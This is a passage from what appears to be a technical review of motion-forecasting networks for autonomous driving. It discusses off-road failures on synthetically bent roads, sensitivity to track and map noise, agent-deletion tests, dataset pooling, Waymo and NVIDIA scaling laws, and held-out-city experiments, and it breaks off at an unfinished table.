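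where μ is the friction coefficient (0.7), g is 9.81 m/s² and R is the radius of the tightest part of the bend. For a curve f, R = (1 + f′²)^1.5 / |f″|. The curve in the example is tightest 8.6 m into the turn, where f′ = 0.45 and f″ = 0.104. This gives R = 12.7 m and v_max = √(0.7 · 9.81 · 12.7) = 9.3 m/s, so the procedure would slow a car approaching at 10 m/s by 7%.

For each scene and each network, the program tries 60 bends and keeps the one that puts the most predicted points off the road. The table gives the share of scenes with at least one off-road point.

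| Method | Original road | Smooth turn | Double turn | Ripple road | Worst of all bends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DATF | 2% | 77% | 76% | 80% | 82% |
| WIMP | 1% | 46% | 50% | 58% | 63% |
| LaneGCN | 1% | 40% | 60% | 62% | 66% |
| Rule-based lane follower | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The lane follower steers along the centre of the lane using a simple model of a car. It never left the road, which shows that a car can drive these bends at the capped speed. DATF did worst, although its training already discourages off-road paths. The off-road percentages include scenes in which failure is almost impossible, such as those with a stationary car. When Bahari and colleagues excluded these scenes, they found off-road forecasts in 81% of the remaining scenes for LaneGCN, 82% for WIMP and 99% for DATF.

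The researchers suspect that the networks rely too much on the car's past track. In most training scenes the past track nearly determines the next three seconds, so a network can do well while mostly ignoring the map. In the altered scenes the bend begins ahead of the car, so the past track contains almost no information about it. The networks often failed on the same scenes. Where LaneGCN failed on a bent road, DATF also predicted a path off the road in 82% of cases, and WIMP did in 61%.

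To check that such roads exist, Bahari and colleagues drew 20,000 random map squares, each 200 m wide, from each of New York, Paris, Hong Kong and a place they call New Mexico, although its map coordinates lie in Mexico City. LaneGCN's map encoder turned each square into 128 numbers, and a search returned the ten real squares most similar to a given bent scene. LaneGCN's forecasts left the road at some of these places but not others.

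Further training on a mixture of original and bent scenes reduced LaneGCN's share of failed scenes from 66% to 46% and its share of off-road points from 23% to 14%. Its errors on the original scenes did not change (1.35 m on average and 2.98 m at the end). Two networks with identical scores on the ordinary test can therefore differ considerably in how well they use the map. The bent test scenes had the same three kinds of bend as the extra training, so the improvement may be smaller on other road shapes.

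### What a worst case can show

The 66% is a worst case over 60 bends, not an estimate of how often LaneGCN would fail in a new city. If each bend independently had a 2% chance of producing an off-road forecast, the chance that at least one of the 60 would do so is 1 − 0.98^60, or about 70%. Real failures are not independent, since they concentrate on sharp bends, but the example shows how far a worst case can be from a typical one.

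LaneGCN's predictions left the road more often on sharper bends. At the gentlest of five settings, they did so in 8% of scenes, even with the search. The figure was 35% at the next setting and 66% at the strongest. For a smooth turn shaped like the one in the example, these settings correspond to turns of about 6°, 17° and 42° within 10 m. A 17° turn is not unusual, so the weakness is not confined to extreme roads. The search for similar streets found examples but did not measure how common such streets are, so the 66% cannot be converted into an expected number of failures per kilometre.

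The speed cap is also high. A car at 9.3 m/s on a 12.7 m radius accelerates sideways at 6.9 m/s², close to the limit of its tyres. At a more ordinary 3 m/s², a driver would take the bend at 6.2 m/s and would already be braking 5 m before it. The altered history is slower than the original but contains no added braking, so the networks receive a track that few real drivers would produce there. They should still not predict a path straight through the kerb, since the map shows the bend plainly.

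The lane follower's perfect score also doesn't show that its forecasts are good, because the test only detects forecasts that are certainly bad. Staying in a lane is much easier than predicting a driver, who may change lanes, turn off or wait for a pedestrian. A method that always follows the lane would make no off-road forecasts but could still be wrong about most turns.

### Newer networks on the same bends

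*Boundary-Guided Trajectory Prediction* (Abouelazm, Liu and colleagues, 2025) repeated the search on HPTR, an attention network trained on Argoverse 2. With 54 bends tried on each of 100 scenes, the share of off-road forecasts rose from 1.5% to 66%. LaneGCN also reached 66%, so the change to attention and a larger dataset had not removed the problem. With only 100 scenes, the margin of error is about nine percentage points.

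Their own version of the network forms its path by mixing the left and right edges of the permitted road. It left the road in only 1% of cases because its output lies between those edges by construction. On ordinary Argoverse 2 scenes, the final error of the best of its six predictions was slightly higher than HPTR's (1.82 against 1.71 m), so its better result on bent roads came from the restriction on its output and not from more accurate prediction in general.

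*A Multi-Loss Strategy for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* (Rahimi and Alahi, 2024) averages over the bends instead of searching for the worst one. Its measure adds up how far each predicted point lies outside the road, including a safety margin, and averages the total over the six modes.

| Network | Dataset | Original roads | Bent roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | nuScenes | 2.73 | 8.89 |
| AutoBot | nuScenes | 1.93 | 4.69 |
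| Wayformer | Argoverse 2 | 0.68 | 4.16 |
| AutoBot | Argoverse 2 | 0.30 | 1.19 |

The scores rise two- to sixfold but remain modest. A path with 60 points whose last ten lie 2.5 m off the road scores 25, so Wayformer's 4.16 could come from one path in six doing this while the rest stay on the road. The average case is much milder than the worst case, though still clearly worse than on the original roads. AutoBot, the smaller network, left the road less than Wayformer on both datasets. In Feng and colleagues' matrix, it also had the lower error on most transfers to a larger dataset.

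*Path Diffuser* (2025) describes the same weakness in traffic simulation models that often default to straight lines when the road bends. None of these tests includes the networks that have led the Argoverse 2 leaderboard since 2023, such as QCNet and DeMo.

*ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) used real roads for a milder test. It sorted about 45,000 WOMD scenes by road layout and kept the most distinctive layouts, mostly long straight corridors, out of training. Compared with scenes on familiar layouts, minFDE was 37% higher for AutoBot, 17% higher for SceneTransformer and 8% higher for Wayformer and MTR. The unfamiliar scenes were not inherently harder, because a simple network without a map or neighbours had a 5% lower error on them. AutoBot lost the most accuracy here, unlike in Rahimi and Alahi's test. The held-out roads are simpler than the training roads,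 so the experiment provides little evidence about sharp bends.

### How centimetres become metres

Tracks are the other main input, and those that a vehicle produces while driving are noisier than benchmark tracks.

Calculating speed from only the last two positions magnifies small position errors, as the noise estimates for Argoverse 2 and WOMD showed. With ten measurements a second and an independent error of 5 cm in each, the forecast is typically off by 4.2 m after six seconds. Fitting a straight line through the last n positions reduces the speed error to

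σ_v = (σ / Δt) · √(12 / (n · (n² − 1)))

where σ is the position error and Δt the time between measurements. With one second of history (n = 11), the speed error is 0.05 m/s and the position error after six seconds is 0.3 m. With five seconds (n = 50), it is only 3 cm.

The longer window gives a more outdated speed when the car is braking, because the fitted line gives the speed in the middle of the window. If the car is braking at 1 m/s², a one-second window gives a speed that is half a second old and 0.5 m/s too high, which adds 3 m to the position error after six seconds. A five-second window adds 15 m. A network learns a compromise between smoothing out noise and reacting to real braking that suits its training tracks. With noisier tracks, it may treat jitter as braking or swerving.

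Real errors are also correlated over time. As a car comes closer, a laser scanner covers more of its side, and the estimated centre of the car can drift. A drift of 30 cm over one second changes the estimated speed by 0.3 m/s, which causes a position error of 1.8 m after six seconds, however many positions the network averages. A heading error of 2° shifts the predicted position sideways by 2.1 m over 60 m, more than half a lane.

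### Adding noise to the tracks

Salehi, Lusvarghi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Trajectory Prediction Under Sensing and V2X Noise*, measured how noise in the tracks affects five attention networks trained on the original Argoverse 2 tracks. The sensor noise they added grows with distance. For a car 40 m away, it has a standard deviation of 4 cm in position, 0.04 m/s in speed and 0.04 radians (2.3°) in heading. Cars that are hidden or too far away get an additional position error, which represents the error in a radio report from another vehicle that may be wrong about its own location. Such messages are called V2X, for vehicle-to-everything.

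The table gives the results for DeMo++, an extended version of DeMo.

| Noise in the tracks | minADE, best of six (m) | minFDE, best of six (m) | FDE, likeliest path (m) | Miss rate, best of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | 1.12 | 3.70 | 12% |
| Sensor noise only | 0.86 | 1.39 | 4.20 | 16% |
| Sensor noise and 0.5 m V2X noise | 1.33 | 1.88 | 5.50 | 23% |
| Sensor noise and 1 m V2X noise | 1.82 | 2.52 | 6.90 | 28% |
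| Sensor noise and 2 m V2X noise | 2.46 | 3.40 | 9.03 | 33% |

Sensor noise alone raised the networks' minFDE by 24% and their minADE by 41%, although Salehi and colleagues call the networks relatively robust to it. The minFDE increase of 0.27 m is larger than the 0.19 m improvement on the leaderboard between BANet in 2022 and DeMo in 2024.

The ranking of the networks changed only partly. With 2 m of V2X noise, minFDE stayed below 4 m for QCNet and DeMo++, which ranked 13th and 8th on the leaderboard, but reached about 5 m for SIMPL, which ranked 134th. Forecast-MAE was the most sensitive of the five networks, although it ranked above SIMPL, at 80th. Errors rose by up to six times across the five.

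The V2X results probably exaggerate the problem. The noise model implies a new error at every time step, so with 2 m of noise a car seems to jump by almost 3 m every tenth of a second. But errors in satellite positioning mostly change slowly. If another vehicle reported a car 2 m too far to the left for five seconds, the reported speed would still be right and the forecast would be off by little more than 2 m, although it might be in the wrong lane.

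After retraining on noisy tracks, DeMo++ and Forecast-MAE stayed within about 1.2 times their original errors at up to 2 m of V2X noise. The noisy tracks therefore still contained most of the information needed for a good forecast, but the original networks could not extract it because they had trained on clean tracks. Smoothing the target's track with a Kalman filter before passing it to the original networks worked less well, with errors about 2.5 times as high for DeMo++ and four times for Forecast-MAE. However, the retrained networks had trained on the same artificial noise used in the test, and a real detector's noise would not match it exactly.

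### Real detectors and trackers

Gaussian noise leaves out the mistakes that distort a track most. *Whose Track Is It Anyway?*, a paper on a forecaster that works without finished tracks, lists fragments and identity switches among them. A fragment occurs when the tracker loses a car behind a truck and starts a new track when the car reappears. With the 5 cm error from above, the predicted position six seconds ahead is off by about 0.9 m with half a second of history, compared with 0.1 m with two seconds. In an identity switch, the tracker confuses two cars. If they are driving side by side in lanes 3.7 m apart and the switch happens at the last time step, the track appears to jump sideways at 37 m/s.

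In *MTP*, a paper on combined tracking and prediction, Weng and Ivanovic (2021) ran forecasters on a tracker's output instead of the true past tracks. They report that forecasts became significantly worse on nuScenes and KITTI, an older German driving dataset, in some cases by an order of magnitude. This is a larger loss than any in the UniTraj transfer matrix, where the worst error was a little over three times the error on the model's original dataset. An increase this large probably comes more from a minority of badly broken tracks than from ordinary jitter.

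In *Towards Motion Forecasting with Real-World Perception Inputs*, Xu, Chambon and colleagues (2023) built a common test for forecasters that use real detection, tracking and mapping, and for end-to-end networks that learn perception and forecasting together. They too found that forecasts were substantially worse with input from perception software than with curated input. An earlier version of the work, *Challenges of Using Real-World Sensory Inputs for Motion Forecasting in Autonomous Driving* (2023), shows that forecasts by AgentFormer, an attention network, become much worse when either the tracks or the map come from perception software and the other stays correct, so neither input alone is responsible for the gap.

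Scoring is also harder with real detections. The survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) explains that each forecast then belongs to a detected object, which the scorer must match to a real one. If the detector misses a distant cyclist, that cyclist gets no forecast. When the error is averaged only over matched agents, missing the difficult ones can lower it, so displacement errors from such tests mean little without the share of agents detected.

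Benchmark tracks contain errors even when they are labelled offline. Neumeyer, Bijelic and Gavrila, in *Learning to Predict Motion from Raw 3D Object Detections*, confirm that an on-board system loses more detections and places objects less precisely than offline labelling. *Training Trajectory Predictors Without Ground-Truth Data* (2025) reports unnatural oscillations in position, speed and heading even in annotated tracks. Forecasters trained on smoother, automatically estimated tracks had lower errors, although the test covered only five KITTI sequences and a small sample of nuScenes.

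Abouelazm and colleagues found a similar problem in Argoverse 2, where 29% of the recorded paths contained at least one step with an acceleration or curvature that a car could not achieve. The share among HPTR's forecasts was 89%, which they attribute to HPTR copying the noise in the recordings. Learning the jitter of one dataset won't help a network predict motion in another.

### Maps built while driving

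Most forecasters rely on a map that a company surveyed in advance. Without one, software can estimate lane lines and road edges from the vehicle's sensors as it drives. These estimates contain errors, especially far away and behind other vehicles, and a forecaster that treats every line as certain may base its predictions on a misplaced one.

Several groups have tried to reduce this problem by having the mapping software estimate how uncertain each map element is and pass this to the forecaster. *Producing and Leveraging Online Map Uncertainty in Trajectory Prediction* (2024) reports up to 15% better accuracy than when the forecaster gets the same estimated maps without the uncertainties. *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction* (2026) found consistent gains with four mapping methods and two forecasters.

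However, *Delving into Mapping Uncertainty for Mapless Trajectory Prediction* (2025) found that these gains depend on how the agent is moving, and therefore proposed using map uncertainty selectively. This is plausible, because predicting the path of a car driving straight at constant speed requires hardly any map information.

These studies compare two versions of an estimated map. Information about the map's errors improves the forecasts, which suggests that the errors reduce accuracy. The 15% measures how much accuracy this information recovers, not how much a forecaster loses when it has no surveyed map.

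### Deleting agents that don't matter

Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Agents*, altered a third input, the neighbours. They had five people watch each scene, drawn from WOMD's validation set, and mark every agent that influenced the driver of the recording vehicle. Only 13% of agents were relevant, even though a mark from any one of the five was enough to count. The others were mostly farther away, and many were parked cars.

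Roelofs and colleagues then deleted all the irrelevant agents and had the networks predict the recording vehicle's path again. The vehicle's actual path was still the correct answer, because the labellers had judged that the driver would have done the same without those agents. The errors are minADE for the best of six predicted paths, averaged over horizons of three, five and eight seconds.

| Network | All agents (m) | Irrelevant agents deleted (m) | Change in the average | Average change per scene, up or down (m) |
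|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++ | 0.376 | 0.395 | +5% | 0.141 |
| SceneTransformer | 0.250 | 0.265 | +6% | 0.067 |
| Wayformer | 0.393 | 0.406 | +3% | 0.101 |

The abstract gives a change of 25 to 38%, which is the last column divided by the first error column. This figure counts decreases in error as well as increases. For MultiPath++, the error fell in 43% of scenes after the deletion. The average error rose by 2 to 8% across all six versions of the networks tested, which would look minor on a benchmark.

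A planner reacts to individual forecasts, however, and in some scenes the error changed by more than 1 m, occasionally by up to 8 m. In one example, SceneTransformer no longer predicted a right turn that the vehicle actually made. On average across the networks, deleting the relevant agents changed the error by 0.145 m per scene, and deleting the irrelevant ones changed it by 0.131 m. There are many more irrelevant agents, though, and when Roelofs and colleagues deleted only as many of them as there were relevant agents, the change was 0.051 m. The networks therefore distinguish between the two groups, but many irrelevant agents together can affect a forecast nearly as much as the few relevant ones.

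One possible reason is that networks use other cars to work out where the road is, although the map already contains this information. In some scenes, deleting irrelevant agents led to forecasts that broke the rules of the road layout. Such a network could be less accurate in a city where people park differently. Another possible reason is that nearly empty scenes are rare in training. Randomly removing stationary agents during training reduced the change per scene from 0.226 to 0.183 m for a version of MultiPath++ that predicts all agents.

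*Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* (2023) disputes the labels, arguing that labellers overlooked indirect effects and judged agents one by one, while the test deletes them together. For instance, the instructions asked labellers to mark only the car directly ahead in a queue of five, even though a driver may brake on seeing the first car's brake lights. Irrelevant agents can also carry useful information. Cars waiting on the cross street suggest that their light is red, so a forecast that changes when they are deleted is not necessarily wrong.

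Navarro and colleagues used the same labels in 2026 for a harder version of the test. They trained networks on WOMD scenes with fewer irrelevant agents, then deleted the irrelevant agents from the 15% of scenes that had the most and tested the networks on those. Compared with ordinary scenes, minFDE rose by 27% for AutoBot, 23% for SceneTransformer and 21% for Wayformer and MTR. It also rose by 12% for the simple network that receives no information about neighbours. Deleting agents can't affect that network, so its increase must come from the crowded scenes being harder to predict. If this difficulty also raised the other networks' minFDE by 12%, the deletion would account for the remaining 9 to 15 percentage points. Testing the networks on the same crowded scenes without deleting any agents would have measured the effect directly.

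## Experiments that add training data

Retraining networks on bent roads or noisy tracks recovered some of the accuracy they had lost on such inputs. The drop in accuracy on new datasets might likewise come from a shortage of training data, in which case more recordings would reduce it. Researchers have tested this by pooling public datasets and by training on much larger private ones.

### Pooling three datasets

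Feng and colleagues measured how well three networks transfer between nuScenes, Argoverse 2 and WOMD, then trained the same networks on all three datasets together, about 2 million trajectories. They scored the networks with Brier-minFDE.

| Network | Weights | Trained on | nuScenes | Argoverse 2 | WOMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | 60.1 million | The test dataset only | 2.86 | 2.08 | 2.13 |
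| MTR | 60.1 million | All three | 2.27 | 1.99 | 2.13 |
| Wayformer | 16.5 million | The test dataset only | 3.06 | 2.38 | 2.10 |
| Wayformer | 16.5 million | All three | 2.32 | 2.12 | 2.09 |
| AutoBot | 1.5 million | The test dataset only | 3.36 | 2.51 | 2.47 |
| AutoBot | 1.5 million | All three | 3.07 | 2.54 | 2.47 |

Training on the pool reduced MTR's error by 21% on nuScenes and 4% on Argoverse 2, but did not change it on WOMD. The gains differed because WOMD supplied almost 90% of the pool. The pool was only 12% larger than WOMD alone, but 11 times as large as Argoverse 2 and 63 times as large as nuScenes. The MTR trained on the pool ranked first on the public nuScenes leaderboard, with an average error of 0.96 m for the best of five paths, against 1.02 m for the next best entry.

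AutoBot gained only 9% on nuScenes and nothing on Argoverse 2. Feng and colleagues attribute this to its small size, since a network with few weights can store less information from additional examples. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025), a paper on a motion generator built like a language model, also found that larger networks brought significant gains when there was enough training data. But size doesn't fully explain the differences, because Wayformer has about a quarter of MTR's weights and gained at least as much.

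The extra data helped most with turns. These are MTR's scores on nuScenes by type of path:

| Path | Trained on nuScenes | Trained on all three | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 2.15 | 2.23 | +4% |
| Straight | 2.58 | 2.31 | −10% |
| Right turn | 4.82 | 3.53 | −27% |
| Left turn | 4.85 | 2.82 | −42% |
| Left U-turn | 5.17 | 2.10 | −59% |

nuScenes contains few turns, and WOMD contains many. The U-turn figure probably rests on a handful of cases. Sorting the same agents by Kalman difficulty, the final error of a Kalman filter, shows a limit. The error fell by 34% for agents with a difficulty of 30 to 50 m, which are common in WOMD, but by only 1% for those above 50 m, which are rare in all three datasets.

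### What the pooled scores don't test

The pool included training scenes from every test dataset, so none of these scores measures accuracy on an unfamiliar dataset. Feng and colleagues do not report results for a network trained on two of the datasets and tested on the third.

Their other results suggest that a network needs to train on those local scenes. MTR's error on Argoverse 2 was 3.63 after training on WOMD alone and 1.99 after training on the pool. The pool adds only 212,000 trajectories to WOMD, most of them from Argoverse 2. Adding this 12% removed the whole transfer loss.

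Another experiment gives a rough estimate of how much data from other datasets help. When AutoBot was trained on 30,000 Argoverse 2 samples alone, its error on Argoverse 2 was 2.90. Training it on 30,000 samples from each of the three datasets, apparently 90,000 in all, reduced the error to 2.80. Training it on all 180,000 Argoverse 2 trajectories reduced the error to 2.51, or by about 0.15 for each doubling of the data. At that rate, tripling the data with more Argoverse 2 scenes would have reduced the error by about 0.24, more than twice the 0.10 reduction from adding scenes from the other two datasets. The same calculation for WOMD gives a similar result.

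Adding training data from a single source also reduces error on other datasets, but slowly. With 60 times as many WOMD trajectories (1.8 million instead of 30,000), AutoBot's error fell by 23% on WOMD, 20% on Argoverse 2 and 16% on nuScenes. Its error on Argoverse 2 was then 3.23, still above the 2.51 of an AutoBot trained on that dataset. If every further doubling reduced the error by the same amount as the earlier ones, closing that gap would take about 70 million WOMD trajectories. The real number is probably higher, because gains from extra data usually shrink as the dataset grows.

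Training AutoBot on synthetic data first did not improve its score. Feng and colleagues generated 30,000 scenarios in a rule-based simulator and trained the model on them before training it on nuScenes. It scored 3.56, compared with 3.55 without the synthetic scenarios. The researchers attribute this to the simplicity of the simulated traffic and its differences from real traffic.

### Waymo's 447,000 hours

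Public datasets are too small to show how much a network can improve with more data. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) used 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers, nearly 800 times as much as WOMD contains. They split it into 541 million training examples, each with five seconds of history and 11 seconds of future motion to predict.

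The network follows MotionLM. An encoder processes the map, the traffic lights and the tracks, and a decoder predicts motion tokens for eight agents at once. The training loss is the cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the agent's actual movement.

The researchers wanted to know how best to use a fixed amount of computation for training. Training computation is roughly the size of the network times the number of examples it processes, so a larger network can process fewer examples with the same amount. They trained 84 networks, with 0.9 million to 118 million weights, using seven different amounts of computation. For each amount, they plotted the loss against network size and fitted a U-shaped curve, whose lowest point gives the best size. The loss rises on either side because smaller networks can't represent the patterns in the data as well and larger ones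 haven't processed enough examples to learn them.

The best number of weights N and the best number of examples D both grew as powers of the compute C:

N ∝ C^0.63

D ∝ C^0.44

With ten times as much compute, the best network has 10^0.63 = 4.3 times as many weights and should train on 10^0.44 = 2.8 times as many examples. Baniodeh and colleagues say that model size should grow about 1.5 times as fast as the dataset, referring to the ratio of the exponents, 0.63 / 0.44 = 1.43. This means that doubling the examples goes with a network 2^1.43 = 2.7 times as large. The exponents have margins of ±0.08 and ±0.06, so the ratio could be from about 1.1 to 1.9.

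The best networks were also small, about one-fiftieth of the ideal size for a language model trained with the same compute. One explanation the researchers offer is that most recorded driving is uneventful, so a network has to process many examples to learn the rarer manoeuvres. Small networks suit vehicles, which have to run them many times a second.

### The power law and its floor

As compute grew, the loss of the best network fell along a curve that a power law plus a constant fits well:

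L(C) = a · C^b + L∞

The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks towards zero and the loss approaches the floor L∞. Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, fitted a curve of the same form to results from NVIDIA, with x, the hours of training data, in place of compute. Their network plans the vehicle's own path for the next three seconds from camera images. Its final error, as a share of its error with 16 hours of data, was

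1.358 · x^(−0.396) + 0.543

Doubling the hours multiplies the first term by 2^(−0.396) = 0.76. At 16 hours this term is 0.45, so the first doubling lowers the error from about 1.00 to 0.89. At 8,192 hours, the largest amount they tried, the term is 0.04 and the total is 0.58, so even unlimited data would reduce the error by less than 7% from there. Naumann and colleagues estimate that a 1% improvement would take another 4,000 hours, a 3% improvement 29,000 hours and a 5% improvement 273,000 hours. These may be underestimates, because a curve fitted to at most 2,048 hours of data predicted that the network would need 4,793 hours to reach an error that it actually needed 8,192 hours to reach.

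When its image-processing part had 24.3 million weights instead of 11.2 million, the NVIDIA network reached the same error with about 3,000 hours of training data instead of 8,192. So the error floor came partly from the small size of the original network, not only from the unpredictability of traffic.

Baniodeh and colleagues could not say what caused the floor in their own results either. They suggest that some of it may be real uncertainty about what drivers will do, and they also suspect the limited size of the dataset, the basic inputs from the perception system, and overlap between examples. They took about nine examples from each 30-second recording, starting 1.5 seconds apart, so much of the data repeats.

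The average error of the best of 12 predicted paths also fell as compute increased, but Baniodeh and colleagues caution that they tested too narrow a range of compute to establish a power law for distance errors.

### Better forecasts and better driving

The Waymo team also ran a closed-loop test, in which the network drives a simulated car and its actions affect what happens next. They first briefly trained each network to plan a path for the automated vehicle along a given route. Every tenth of a second, the network sampled 128 possible paths. The software picked the one closest on average to the others, with an adjustable preference for making progress, and the car followed it until the next sample. The researchers tuned this preference until all the networks drove about equally assertively. Some of the surrounding agents replayed recorded motion, and others were simulated and could react.

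Baniodeh and colleagues counted a 30-second scenario as a failure if the car caused a collision, or if it got much farther or much less far than the human driver had. The number of failures fell as training compute grew, following a curve similar to that of the loss. Earlier studies had often found that better forecasting scores did not lead to better driving, but they compared different designs, while Baniodeh and colleagues changed only the scale. Two of their three failure criteria measure similarity to a human driver, so fewer failures do not necessarily mean fewer collisions.

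By contrast, Naumann and colleagues found in their own simulator that, on two highway scenarios with little traffic, the car drove farther before leaving the road as training data increased up to 256 hours. With more data, the distance stayed at about 1 km, although the prediction error kept falling. They suggest that small mistakes take the car into positions that human drivers rarely get into, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover.

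In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a similar plateau after about 20,000 scenes for a network that imitates recorded drivers in WOMD. They also trained simple classifiers to predict, from the network's internal values, where nearby vehicles would be one to four seconds later. Networks trained on more scenes got better at ignoring distant vehicles, but before near-collisions they still registered the dangerous vehicle too late. Extra scenes from the same dataset contain few near-collisions.

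### Drawing more futures and learning from other drivers

Baniodeh and colleagues also varied the compute used for each forecast. They drew between 8 and 1,024 futures from a network and grouped them into six paths. Drawing more futures let small networks compete with larger ones, but the gains shrank. Past a certain point, a larger network with fewer draws was more accurate for the same compute.

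Baniodeh and colleagues also removed the automated vehicle's own path from the training data, leaving only the surrounding agents, and tested how well the networks predicted the automated vehicle. The networks still did reasonably well and improved with compute at a similar rate. In this test, ten miles of observing other agents were as useful as two to three miles of recordings of the vehicle's own human driver. The researchers see this as a possible way to prepare for new areas without extensive data collection there. But the same Waymo cars recorded all the tracks, so the experiment only shows transfer between drivers on the same streets.

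All of the study's recordings come from Waymo's cars, sensors and software, in cities such as San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles, and it reports no test on a city or dataset left out of training. It shows how the error falls on Waymo's own kind of driving, but provides no evidence about other settings. Naumann and colleagues used data from more than ten countries and tested on regions left out of training. Their gains from added data therefore carry over to new streets, though these were recorded for the same project, and the network predicted only the recording vehicle's own path.

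### Leaving out a city

Removing one city from the training data shows what its recordings contribute. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026) does this with NAVSIM, a benchmark for networks that plan the vehicle's own path from sensor data. NAVSIM scores each path from 0 to 100 for staying on the road, avoiding collisions and making progress. Without Pittsburgh, which supplies 9% of the training scenes, two networks scored about 11 points lower on Pittsburgh test scenes and less than one point lower in the other cities. A general shortage of data would have lowered scores more evenly across cities.

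Much of this loss seems to come from networks memorizing particular streets. In the standard split, 90% of the test scenes lie within 4 m of a training scene. Poh and colleagues made a new split with separate areas for training and testing. They trained networks on each split and tested them on the same 7,941 scenes, which were in neither training set. The three networks that use sensors scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower when trained on the new split, while a simple network that receives only the vehicle's own motion scored 1.5 points lower. The network with the largest loss scored 6.9 points lower on scenes where a training drive in the old split had passed the same place in the same direction, and 0.7 points lower elsewhere.

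An earlier study found that removing Pittsburgh from the training data did not reduce the accuracy of one of these networks. However, its test included artificially re-rendered scenes, which may make a familiar street harder to recognize. Poh and colleagues used only recorded scenes.

A network that receives a map gains less from memorizing the road, though it could still learn how drivers behave at a particular junction. Poh and colleagues cite earlier work that found geographic overlaps of about 85% in the standard nuScenes split and 54% in the Argoverse 2 split. These overlaps make it more likely that transfer studies overstate a network's accuracy on the dataset it was originally trained on, and that part of the gain from adding local data comes from familiarity with the test streets.

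### Variety against volume

In *Beyond Features*, Bosch researchers compared L4 recordings from two places in one dataset, Stuttgart in Germany and Sunnyvale in California. Both sets of recordings used the same sensors and software. The researchers trained QCNet on data from each place separately and from both together, and measured Brier-minFDE.

| Trained on | Tested in Stuttgart | Tested in Sunnyvale |
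|---|---|---|
| Stuttgart | 1.34 | 1.30 |
| Sunnyvale | 2.42 | 1.35 |
| Both | 1.32 | 1.17 |

The network trained in Stuttgart was slightly more accurate in Sunnyvale than the network trained in Sunnyvale, so its transfer loss was negative. This is partly because the Sunnyvale set is small. It seems to supply only about a seventh of the test agents, judging by how the two cities' scores combine into the overall average. Adding the Sunnyvale data to the Stuttgart data lowered the error by 10% in Sunnyvale and 1% in Stuttgart. The researchers conclude that training data should come from varied places, but the combined set was also larger, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of variety from the effect of more data.

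Training QCNet on Argoverse 2 before L4 did not improve its result on L4. It scored 1.31, against 1.29 when trained on L4 alone. The L4 dataset has 90,000 scenarios and may already have been large enough for its own test. Pooling helped a lot on nuScenes, which is far smaller.

Jaiswal (2026), in *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization*, kept the amount of training data fixed. He trained one network on 63,000 scenarios from nuPlan and another on a 63,000-scenario mixture of nuPlan and Argoverse 2, then tested both on Argoverse 2 validation scenes. The network trained on the mixture had 16.5% lower error. But about three quarters of the mixture came from Argoverse 2, the test dataset, so this is mainly another case of local data helping. Also, nuPlan, which Jaiswal counts as one geography, covers several cities on two continents.

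The scores of two networks are also not strictly comparable. The score measures a network's error in predicting its own internal description of the next moments, and each network learns its own description. The paper's other evidence is that training on 200,000 Argoverse 2 scenarios gave a worse score than training on the mixture of 63,000, but that result comes from a single training run that became unstable.

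### Leaving out a whole dataset

*SMART* (2024) trained a network that predicts motion tokens, using only nuPlan data, and tested it on WOMD. The paper reports good overall results, especially for interactions between agents and for keeping to the drivable area. The scores measure how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic, so they can't be compared with the accuracy that forecasters lose on new datasets.

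For human motion, Gao, Luan and colleagues (2025) trained *OmniTraj* on ten pooled datasets and tested it on two others. Its errors were 70% and 74% lower than those of an earlier network that had also trained on several datasets. Both the data and the design had changed, so they tested the effect of one difference separately, which was giving the network the number of positions per second as an input. Using recordings of basketball players, they trained on tracks with 5 and 2.5 positions a second and tested on tracks with one. Adding this input reduced the final error by 51% with the same training data. Without it, the network can't tell whether a player who moved 2 m between two positions is walking or sprinting.

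Here, describing the data correctly halved the error without any new recordings. A team that adds recordings could choose them by their similarity to the target dataset, using a distance like the one Westny and colleagues tested as a predictor of transfer.

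## Model design, adaptation and uncertainty estimates

Training on recordings from a new city is the most dependable way to reduce the loss of accuracy there, but collecting them everywhere is slow and expensive. Researchers have therefore also changed the networks, either by building in knowledge that should hold in every city or by letting a network adapt after it is deployed in a new one. Others expect errors to grow on unfamiliar data and try to detect which forecasts are unreliable.

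### Motion equations and coordinates

Cars in Singapore and Boston meet different junctions, but they steer in the same way. The bicycle model approximates a car by one front wheel and one rear wheel. It describes the car's state by position (x, y), heading θ and speed v, which change at these rates:

dx/dt = v · cos θ

dy/dt = v · sin θ

dθ/dt = v · tan δ / L

dv/dt = a

Here δ is the steering angle, L the distance between the axles and a the acceleration. A network that uses these equations only has to predict how the car steers and accelerates. If the approaching car travels at 10 m/s and turns by 0.2 radians (11°) a second, the equations place it 9.9 m ahead and 1.0 m to the left after one second. The equations rule out impossible paths in any city, but which of the possible paths a driver chooses depends on local roads and habits.

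*A Generalizable Physics-guided Causal Model for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (Zong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the equations to produce six starting paths. For each path, a small network predicts the turning rate and acceleration from the car's state, and a numerical solver converts them into a path. Attention layers then compare the six paths with the map and the other agents, and a final layer outputs the forecast. The equations provide a good first guess, but the forecast may violate them because nothing forces the final layer to obey them. *Trajectron++* applies its car model last, so its forecasts always obey that model.

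The second part of the design splits the network's description of the map into two halves and replaces the second half with random numbers. Training penalises any difference between the forecasts with and without the replacement. Zong and colleagues call the first half "domain-invariant", meaning it should hold in every city. But in one of their two tests the training data came from Pittsburgh alone, and such data can't show which features of a map are peculiar to Pittsburgh. The split may help simply because it stops the network from relying on too much map detail.

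The table gives the minFDE in metres for the best of six paths after six seconds, with no training on the test dataset.

| Network | nuPlan (Pittsburgh) to nuScenes | WOMD (10% of it) to nuPlan |
|---|---|---|
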